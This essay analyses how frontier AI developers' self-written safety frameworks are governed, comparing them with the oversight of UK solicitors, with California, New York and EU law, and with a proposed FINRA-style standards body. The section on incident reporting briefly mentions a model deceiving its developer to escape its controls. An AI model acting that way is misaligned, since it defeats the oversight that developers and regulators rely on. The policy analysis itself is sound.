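For now, each leading developer writes its own safety framework, decides whether its models have crossed the thresholds in it and usually chooses who checks its work. California and the European Union have attached legal duties to such frameworks, and New York will do so in January 2027. The only steps lawmakers have taken towards licensing private AI regulators are some pending bills and a pilot in Connecticut.

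### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

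| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can amend the framework? | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The company's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Google, which names no particular decision-maker |
| Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The leadership, advised by the same group | Google's internal governance bodies |
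| Who can stop a release? | The same two people, or the board | The leadership, or the board's Safety and Security Committee | Google's internal governance bodies |
| What outside review does the company promise? | Compulsory review in a few cases, and otherwise an aim | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Outside experts when Google thinks it appropriate |
| Can competitors' behaviour lower the safeguards? | Yes, because the strictest standards are only recommendations to the whole industry | Yes, on conditions | Yes, as Google warned in its February 2025 version |

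Anthropic gives the most detail. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers what its models can do, what precautions it has taken and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Its own experts draft the report and their colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, usually hear about the decision afterwards.

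The Responsible Scaling Officer is one employee who proposes amendments to the policy, decides what it means, approves decisions about models under it and receives complaints that someone has broken it. In the regulation of lawyers, the SRA, the LSB, a disciplinary tribunal and the courts share that work.

Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world, but that holding back would achieve little because its rivals' systems pose the same risk. If this argument plays a major part in the decision to proceed, the two executives can't take the decision alone, and the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that the reports also let Anthropic signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even as it carries on. This gives the public a useful warning,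 but it is odd for a safety rule to let a company carry on after giving it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the leadership can accept or reject its advice. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards during development as well.

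All three companies worry about being the only one to hold back. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment, and satisfy itself that it will not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the industry norm, as AiNews reported, but this promise weakens if the norm falls.

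Anthropic instead lists two circumstances in which it will delay. The first is that it clearly leads the field in highly capable models and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are worse. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the commercial pressure to release would be greatest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it has not committed to one.

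### How Anthropic changed its main promise

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, was much simpler. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still summarised it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptably low. This commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

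Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, it recommends that once AI dramatically speeds up AI research, developers protect their models well enough to defeat the strongest plausible attackers, including states. Anthropic itself plans at that point to run ambitious research projects on security, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

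Anthropic argued that a developer that stops alone may make the world more dangerous, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. It accepted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument may be right, but a company that wanted to keep selling its products would be expected to make it too, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the company is acting on the argument or on its commercial interest. Clementi had the same trouble with the Bar Council, whose restrictive rules certainly served barristers and might also have served the public. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval for its change, whereas a legal regulator today would have to persuade the LSB before loosening a central rule.

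The new version did add some checks, including Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals against which Anthropic grades itself, although it calls the goals "not hard commitments". Later amendments gave the trust more power over outside reviews. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy, five of them that year, and it logs the changes in each.

Developers can have good reasons to amend their frameworks often, because the technology changes quickly and some early rules were clumsy. But when a developer breaks a rule and then changes it, it is hard to tell whether the developer or the rule was at fault. Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page several ways it fell short during the policy's first year. One set of tests was three days past the three-month limit, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the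 lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the limit to six months, because the shorter one had led to rushed work. This was probably sensible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses. But Anthropic itself judged how much its breach mattered and rewrote the rule it had broken.

OpenAI has also narrowed its framework. The 2025 version no longer treats mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

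### Are safety decisions independent of commercial ones?

The LSB judges a legal regulator's independence by how it would look to an informed outsider. The equivalent test for an AI developer would be whether the people who decide if a model is safe enough are also responsible for selling it.

None of the three companies would pass the test. Anthropic's chief executive is responsible for both its revenue and its Risk Reports. In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's safety advisers report to the leaders who decide when to launch products. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to bodies inside Google. The more independent bodies oversee these decision-makers, and the protection they give depends on how much they know and how often decisions need their agreement.

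#### OpenAI's board committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee would keep these powers. The agreement with Delaware also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security.

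That last rule is the closest the industry has to the separation that Parliament imposed on lawyers, and state officials help enforce it. But it requires directors to disregard financial interests in some decisions and consider them in others. The Law Society could not satisfy the LSB by telling its council to disregard solicitors' interests only some of the time. When OpenAI signed the agreements, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, did not, so the committee has at least one member without divided loyalties.

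The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff to tell it which decisions deserve its attention.

#### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust so that people without a financial stake in the company could choose a majority of its board. The trust's formal influence over safety is therefore large but slow. If the trustees thought the chief executive was making reckless decisions, they could in time elect directors who would replace the chief executive.

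The trust has less power over any particular decision. Anthropic's board must consult it about amendments to the safety policy but can adopt them against its advice. The trust normally learns of a Risk Report only after the two executives have approved it. But since April 2026, the trustees have been able to demand an outside review of a report, and Anthropic can't appoint a reviewer without their approval. Anthropic must also brief them regularly on training plans, test results and safeguards.

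These are real powers, and the choice of reviewer matters a great deal. The trust can also comment publicly to some extent, as it does at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). But to stop a release, the trust would have to work through the board, except where Anthropic relied heavily on the argument about rivals. The LSB has the opposite weakness, because it can veto a rule before it takes effect but has no say in who sits on the SRA's board.

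#### Staff who see a problem

Employees may notice a breach long before any trustee does, and Anthropic lets them report it anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. At least one board member receives any complaint about the officer. The board also gets a quarterly summary of all reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two further channels, one for emergencies and one for general suggestions. In 2026, Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

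Anthropic also promises not to retaliate and not to use contracts that stop former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. All this is better than many companies offer. The main gap is that the reports go to people inside the company, whereas SRA staff have a statutory route to the LSB if the Law Society threatens their independence. California has partly closed this gap by protecting certain AI safety staff who take a serious concern to the authorities.

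#### A decision to wait

Companies can put safety first without being forced to. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training phase of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had taken a similar step. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes Anthropic's step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which differs from a delay in training.

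A six-week delay is costly in this industry, so the announcement is some evidence that safety arguments influence decisions inside the company. It is poor evidence of independence, because the executives who chose the delay can also decide when it has achieved enough.

### What can the law do about a weak framework?

A law can make a developer publish a safety framework, punish the developer for breaking it, or let an official decide that the framework isn't good enough. The third power is closest to the LSB's power over lawyers' rules, and of the three laws below, only the EU's provides it.

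| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer publish a framework? | Yes | Yes | It must show its framework to the Commission if it has signed the code of practice; the public may get only a summary |
| Can an authority punish a breach of the developer's own framework? | Yes | Yes | Only if the breach also breaks a duty in the Act |
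| Can an authority find the framework inadequate and order changes? | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, and enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

#### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that covers its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and internal governance. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a significant change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

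The company must then follow its framework. The state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't, or if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance. But if the framework covers the required topics, the attorney general can't object that a threshold is too high. A cautious company with a detailed framework therefore runs more legal risk than a lax one with a vague framework, so every company's lawyers have a reason to prefer a vague one.

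The penalty for each violation is small. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the LSB can fine a regulator up to 5% of its regulatory income. A court could find several violations, but even ten would cost that company only 2% of its annual revenue.

A less obvious weakness is that the law may enforce a different document from the one the public has heard of. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework for SB 53 and the public summary of its EU framework. When OpenAI published it in May, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

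If Anthropic appointed an outside reviewer without the trust's approval, it would break its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it would probably break SB 53 only if its compliance framework also promised to get that approval. Lying about the appointment could put a company in more legal trouble than admitting it, because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

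The first public dispute was over how to interpret a framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing a coding model without some of the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were required only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. As of early December, the attorney general appears to have brought no public case over this or any other alleged breach.

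#### New York

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Officials could have challenged a developer's judgement about that risk as well as its honesty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended Act follows California's law much more closely.

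New York's Act still differs from California's in two ways that may matter. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the Act. A permanent office can build expertise and compare companies' frameworks, which an attorney general with many other duties may never do. But the office will not approve frameworks in advance, and nobody can enforce the Act until January.

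#### The European Union

The AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of control over a model or help with biological weapons. The duty applies directly, so a company can't meet it by following a framework that does too little.

Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts delivered the code to the Commission in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Signatories must write a safety and security framework, give it to the Commission and send a report on each covered model before putting the model on the market. In many cases they must also use independent outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, so it must persuade the Commission in some other way that it complies.

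The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to comply with the Act. If an evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. In this respect it has more power over an AI developer than the LSB has over the SRA, because the LSB cannot intervene in an individual case.

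The LSB, however, approves rule changes in advance, whereas a developer can amend its framework first and wait to see whether the Commission objects. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026 and appears not to have publicly fined a developer or ordered one to change its framework. It may have pressed companies in private, as the LSB often does.

### What outsiders find out, and when

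Authorities can use these powers only if they know that something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a security incident that involved both Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and an evaluation of OpenAI's own models. Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own the same month.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, named two signs of growing risk: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced stronger monitoring, which added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level. This means that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems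 without a person guiding each step.

The public therefore learned from OpenAI that there had been an incident, that a model was becoming dangerous and that the company was responding. Hugging Face could also have disclosed the incident, since it affected Hugging Face's own systems. If an incident stays inside a developer's systems, there may be no outside victim to notice it.

The law might not have revealed the July incidents either. In California, most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another kind covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A breach that hurt nobody could easily fall outside these definitions. The EU code is stricter and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the reports go to officials and the public may never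 see them. Similarly, the SRA had a file of warnings about PM Law that the firm's clients could not read.

In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's share prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and on 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its general pace of progress and its expectations of future models, not on anything it had seen in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

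The day before, Anthropic had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company is heading. The difference matters for oversight because Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. If the company has crossed it but no existing model has, it is unclear whether that requirement applies yet. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides such questions of interpretation.

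METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had already read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic estimated that progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

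Outside review worked fairly well here. METR had real access, reached its own view and published its disagreement. But it could not tell readers about some of the evidence, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models, because Anthropic had redacted material that might help rival developers. Those forecasts became central in November, when Anthropic based its decision on what it expected to happen.

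Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He called for a law to require them across the industry and conceded that, without them, the public will struggle to believe companies' own accounts of how safe they are. Anthropic brought in its evaluators voluntarily, and SB 53 would not oblige it to keep them unless it had promised to in its compliance framework.

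## Where does the comparison with a profession break down?

In a safety framework, the company makes the promises. The rules for lawyers bind law firms, but many also bind each lawyer personally, and a solicitor who changes jobs keeps those duties. If the LSB's model works only because lawyers have personal duties, it will not work for AI developers, whose staff have none.

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes a version of this objection, arguing that AI development lacks four things that medicine has: a common aim backed by a duty to put the patient first, a shared history and norms, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and ways to hold people to account. Lawyers have all four to some degree, so the argument also applies to a comparison with law. Other differences between AI development and law have little to do with ethics, such as the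 small number of leading developers.

### Misleading a court and skipping a safety test

If a manager at a bank tells the in-house solicitor running a lawsuit to assure the court that a damaging document does not exist, she must refuse. Under section 188 of the 2007 Act, she owes the court a duty "to act with independence in the interests of justice", which overrides any conflicting obligation except one under the criminal law. The SRA's code for solicitors makes her personally accountable wherever she works, and the SRA's (2018) principles for everyone it regulates put the wider public interest above a client's interests.

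If she obeys the manager, she will probably be struck off, meaning she can no longer practise as a solicitor. The SRA's *A guide to the application of Principle 1* (2019) quotes a Lord Chief Justice who called misleading the court "one of the most serious offences that an advocate or litigator can commit". Exceptions for dishonest solicitors are rare. The New Law Journal (2025) reported one in which the disciplinary tribunal instead imposed a 12-month suspension, citing medical evidence and the absence of harm to clients.

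Pressure at work seldom excuses a solicitor's dishonesty. In 2018 the High Court struck off three solicitors whom the tribunal had given only suspended suspensions. One was the compliance officer of a firm whose owner was faking interpreters' invoices to claim legal aid money. She told the owner it was fraud, but then spent a few days helping to check that the fake invoices were consistent, and reported nothing for more than eight months. The tribunal had sympathised because she was protecting a friend in poor health, but the court held that loyalty could not excuse dishonesty.

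Suppose an AI company tells an engineer to skip a test for biological weapons risk to release a model on time. She can refuse, and she may have a protected way to report the problem, but the company can give the task to a colleague. If she skips the test herself, nobody can stop her working as an engineer. The company may have broken the law if its framework promised the test, but she probably hasn't. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that two professional bodies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and its engineering counterpart, the IEEE, have no power over who may practise.

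The bank's manager knows that he is asking the solicitor to risk her career, and that any other solicitor he asks will face the same risk. The engineer's manager is asking the engineer to risk much less.

A lawyer's duty to the public is narrow. A solicitor must not lie to the court, but she may help a bank do something lawful that hurts thousands of people. It is also fairly easy to tell whether someone has lied about a document, whereas engineers can honestly disagree about whether a test is needed. The closest equivalent in AI would be a duty not to mislead whoever decides whether a model is safe. An engineer would breach it by falsifying test results, but not by openly arguing that a test was redundant.

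### Law firms are businesses too

Many law firms are companies, as AI developers are, and the SRA regulates the firms as well as the people in them. The SRA's code for firms requires each firm to have effective governance, systems and controls, and to keep records that prove it is following the rules. If a firm fails to meet these requirements, the SRA can act against the firm, its managers, its compliance officers and any employee responsible.

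The 2007 Act also had to deal with owners who have no professional ethics to appeal to, because it let non-lawyers own legal businesses. These firms are the nearest thing in legal services to an AI company with outside investors. Part 5 of the Ministry of Justice's Act gives their regulator several powers that don't depend on anyone being a lawyer:

- Non-lawyer owners, managers and employees must not cause, or substantially contribute to, a breach of professional rules by the firm or its lawyers.
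- The regulator can demand information from the owners as well as from the firm.
- It can fine the firm, a manager or an employee, and can suspend or revoke the firm's licence.
- It can ban people from managing or working for any firm of this kind if they break these duties, whether deliberately or through neglect.

An investor who pressed a firm's solicitors to hide a document from a court would break the law. A similar statute for AI could forbid investors and executives from pressing staff to skip a required test, and ban offenders from senior jobs at any AI developer.

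Every law firm must also name two compliance officers, one for legal practice and one for finance and administration, who must promptly report serious breaches to the SRA. Only the legal practice officer must be an authorised lawyer, so the finance officer is the better precedent for a named person inside an AI company who answers to an outside regulator. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a similar job but answers only to Anthropic.

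The SRA's *Compliance officers*, published in December 2025, reports discouraging findings about how well these officers do their work. SRA staff visited 25 firms and interviewed 36 officers, who over three years had received 1,377 internal reports of possible breaches and passed nine of them to the SRA. This is less alarming than it looks, because three firms produced 82% of the internal reports, as the software company The Access Group noted, and many reports may have been about slips too minor to pass on. The officers' ignorance is harder to excuse. Only one legal practice officer could describe all the duties of the role, and only half of the 36 had read the SRA's guidance on reporting. On average, the officers spent 26% of their time on compliance.

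About three-quarters of them were also owners of the firm, so they might have to report themselves. The Law Gazette reported that in some firms where client money went missing, the person in control was also the compliance officer. In 2026 the LSB approved a rule against combining the two roles. Armstrong, in *Strengthening effective oversight*, explained on the SRA's behalf that anyone who can "unilaterally" make significant management decisions may not be the compliance officer of a firm with turnover above £600,000 or more than £2 million of client money, with a few exemptions. Legal Futures' *SRA presses on with separating management and compliance roles* reported that the £2 million threshold would cover 99% of client money while reducing the number of small firms affected from 1,302 to 576. The rule is one of the changes the SRA put on hold in September.

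According to VinciWorks' *SRA pushes ahead with major compliance reforms despite industry opposition*, the Law Society doubted that the SRA's rule would work in small firms, because the owner often keeps practical control whoever has the title. A safety officer whose job depends on the chief executive would have the same problem. The SRA's wording might not even cover a company like Anthropic, because the chief executive and the safety officer decide together rather than either deciding alone.

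### Who would the overseer oversee?

Each AI developer writes its own safety framework, so there is no separate regulator for an overseer to supervise. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the LSB exactly.

The comparison may break down partly because it matches safety frameworks with the SRA's code, when they are much more like a law firm's office manual. Of the law firms in the compliance officer review, 94% had an office manual and an internal compliance policy. A firm writes these to suit its own work, and the SRA can ask whether they are good enough. Clark and Hadfield describe the general approach as management-based regulation, in which a company must assess its own risks and write a plan for managing them, sometimes with approval from a government or outside body, and faces penalties if it has no plan or ignores it. California's SB 53 is a mild form of this.

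The SRA, not the LSB, checks law firms' office manuals. A public body that examined developers' frameworks directly would be doing the SRA's job. It would need inspectors, technical experts and access to the companies' systems, and the LSB has never needed anything similar for law firms. A true equivalent of the LSB would have a role only if another body first set or applied common rules for developers.

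### Who gets hurt, and who can complain?

A law firm's client usually knows who let them down. When hired, solicitors must tell clients in writing how to complain and whether they can go to the Legal Ombudsman. Firms with non-lawyer owners must also be covered by insurance and compensation arrangements. Complaints help the regulator as well as the client. The rising number of reports about PM Law was one of the clearest warnings the SRA had.

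AI can harm people who have never used it. If a model helped someone make a dangerous virus, most victims would have no connection with the developer and no contract to sue on. Mittelstadt adds that developers may never learn what their design choices led to, and that a problem can rarely be traced to one person or action.

The worst harms may also be too rare for complaints to reveal the risk. A developer with a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe each year would have an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one, while a developer ten times safer would have a 98% chance. After ten years without a catastrophe, a regulator that looked only at past harm would have very little idea which developer was which.

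Lawyers can also harm people who are not their clients. The Post Office prosecuted many of the people who ran its branches because a faulty computer system showed money missing. These people were the opponents of the Post Office's lawyers, so a system built around clients' complaints did little for them. Bindman (2024), a solicitor writing about the scandal while the SRA was still investigating, was proud of the profession's standards but thought turning them into enforced rules "has been problematic".

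Many AI harms have an obvious victim, such as a customer who loses money after bad advice from a chatbot, and an ombudsman could deal with those. But an overseer would have to judge catastrophic risks from test results, near misses and its own inspections, because the first complaint would come too late.

### Thousands of firms or a handful

The SRA supervises 5,569 firms for compliance with the money-laundering rules. In one recent year it inspected or reviewed 833 of them and found only 112 fully compliant, according to Comsure's *One in three UK law firms is not compliant with AML regulations*. With so many firms, a regulator can compare them, see what normal practice looks like and close the worst without much effect on the supply of lawyers.

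Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. That makes supervision easier in one way, because an overseer could study each one in depth. Warnings about PM Law got lost among those about thousands of other firms, which could hardly happen to warnings about OpenAI. But closing a leading developer would have enormous consequences, and the company would know that. The overseer would also depend on the same few companies for much of its information and probably for many of its recruits, so the risk of regulatory capture would be high.

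Compensation would also be harder. The whole profession pays into the solicitors' Compensation Fund, but a handful of AI developers could not spread the cost of a catastrophe as widely, and that cost might bankrupt them all.

The LSB also oversees a body that is too big to close, the SRA. The comparison with AI holds up well here, though it is not very encouraging.

### Distance from government

Lawyers need regulators that ministers don't control, partly because lawyers sometimes act against the state. AI developers don't usually defend citizens against the government, so this reason applies to them only weakly. Ministers also have a better claim to be involved in overseeing AI, because how much risk the public should bear is a political question.

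There are other reasons, though, to keep an AI overseer at some distance from ministers. Clark and Hadfield warned that a country might delay or give up AI regulation to avoid falling behind its rivals. A minister who wants the national AI industry to win has a conflict of interest, just as the companies do. Governments also use AI, and a minister who could order changes to a model might be tempted to remove answers that embarrassed the government. An AI overseer would often need protection from ministers who want something approved, whereas lawyers' regulators mostly need it from ministers who want somebody punished.

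### Moving abroad or keeping a model in-house

A solicitor can't easily escape the SRA by moving abroad, because the clients, the courts and the reserved work are in England and Wales. AI developers have more freedom because they can train a model in one country and sell it in many others. Clark and Hadfield argued that regulation organised by nation state does not fit such an industry.

Moving is still expensive for a company that needs huge data centres and scarce staff, and it doesn't help much if the rules apply wherever the product is sold. The EU's AI Act already works this way, so a developer that wants to avoid it has to give up European customers.

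A company can also use a powerful model internally for months before it sells anything, perhaps to speed up its own research. Rules that apply at the point of sale would not cover this use. The regulation of lawyers covers in-house work fairly well because the duties belong to the individual solicitor. Most of the SRA's code still applies to a solicitor who works in a bank's legal department, and only the part about serving the public, such as the rules on complaints, does not.

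AI engineers are not licensed, so legal duties have to fall on the company or depend on the model. SB 53 uses the computing power spent on training to determine which developers it covers, so a developer can be covered before it releases anything. This is a workable substitute for licensing, but a regulator still has to find out what the company is doing with the model.

### Could AI engineers become a profession?

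Governments could try to create personal duties for AI. The ACM already has a code of ethics, but Mittelstadt cites a 2018 study that found it had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. Research on other professions suggests that a code changes behaviour only when an organisation makes it part of its culture and enforces it. The ACM can expel members who ignore its code, but expulsion is a mild punishment because nobody needs to be a member to write software.

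Attempts to license software engineers have gone badly. In 1998, Texas became the first US state to license them. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022) reports that licensing was unpopular with practitioners and that the Association for Computing Machinery opposed it as "premature" and unlikely to make software more reliable. Canada has also had trouble, because software engineers' work overlaps with that of other software developers, according to *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023).

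Several writers want to try again to create a profession, this time for AI developers. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) proposes a single licensed profession modelled on medicine, so that developers could refuse unethical work without suffering for it. *Statutory Professions* suggests a smaller profession, the "AI Architect", who would handle compliance and monitoring. Mittelstadt would start with people who build high-risk systems, such as police facial recognition.

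Licensing everyone who works on AI looks impractical, because the teams are large, often spread over several countries, and drawn from many disciplines. A licence would also achieve little unless the law reserved some step for licence holders. The bank in the earlier example can't hand its lawsuit to an unlicensed clerk, because conducting litigation is reserved work. In AI, the reserved step might be signing the assessment that a model is safe enough to release. Each developer would then need only a few licensed people, but it could not release the model if all of them refused to sign.

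This narrower version is more promising, but it has two problems. First, experts do not yet agree on what a competent assessment involves, so a tribunal would struggle to punish someone for signing a careless one. It could still punish someone for signing a false one from the first day. Second, the signatory might take the blame for a decision that the chief executive forced through. Mittelstadt supports licensing but also warns that focusing on unethical individuals can distract from unethical companies.

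### Which parts of the model need a profession?

Most of the LSB's own powers don't depend on there being a profession. It approves rules, demands information, gives directions and fines organisations, but it doesn't discipline individual lawyers. A legislature could create the same powers over AI companies now. Lay majorities, named compliance officers and duties on owners don't need a profession either.

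The duty to refuse an employer's order, and being struck off for obeying it, depend on there being a profession. So does Clementi's argument that practitioners take rules more seriously when their own profession writes them. AI developers might feel the same about frameworks they write themselves, but each developer can rewrite its framework when it becomes inconvenient.

Professional ethics also make light supervision possible. The SRA can leave most firms unvisited in a given year because it relies on most solicitors to behave properly unsupervised and to report those who don't. The failed law firms show that this can go badly wrong even when solicitors have personal duties and can be struck off. An overseer of AI developers could rely less on professional ethics, so it would need to inspect more often and in more depth than the SRA does. The law could partly compensate by requiring staff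 to be truthful with safety assessors and banning anyone who lies to them from working in the industry. The rules for law firms already include a ban of this kind for non-lawyers, who hold no professional licence.

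## Who would oversee an industry-run AI standards body or private verifiers?

In England, the LSB oversees the SRA, which regulates solicitors. AI has no equivalent of the SRA, but two American proposals would create something like it. One is for a standards body funded by the leading AI companies. The other is for private firms, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), that would assess developers under a government licence. Somebody would then have to do the LSB's job of checking that these bodies were working properly. The companies now planning a standards body intend to launch it without an overseer.

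### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body for the most advanced AI models. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI companies would fund the body, which would vet models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

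Hassabis took the idea from FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Trump administration was already working on something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

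AI companies had their own reasons to favor a permanent standards body with published tests. It would at least be more predictable than ad hoc government intervention, and the companies would help write the tests. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to one of its models at the government's request. Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

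The heads of the leading companies did not all agree, though. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, able from its first day to block a release. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### How does the SEC control FINRA?

A firm that buys and sells securities for the American public generally has to join FINRA, which writes rules for its members, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives the SEC stronger powers over FINRA than the LSB has over the SRA.

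FINRA must file any change to its rules with the SEC. In most cases the SEC publishes the proposal for comment and can approve it only if it finds the change consistent with the Act. Some changes, including many to fees, take effect on filing, but the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. The LSB, by contrast, must approve a change unless one of the listed grounds for refusal applies. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules, or delete parts of them, by making a rule of its own. The LSB can direct the SRA to start changing a rule but cannot write the new one.

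The SEC can review individual cases too. If FINRA fines or expels a broker, the broker can appeal to the SEC, which can reduce or cancel the penalty. Parliament deliberately kept the LSB out of cases like this.

If FINRA fails to enforce its rules, the SEC can censure it, limit its activities, or suspend or revoke its registration. The SEC can also remove a FINRA director who has no reasonable excuse for failing to enforce the rules, whereas the LSB cannot remove members of the SRA's board. The SEC used one of its milder powers in 1996, when it censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market. The predecessor agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better supervision.

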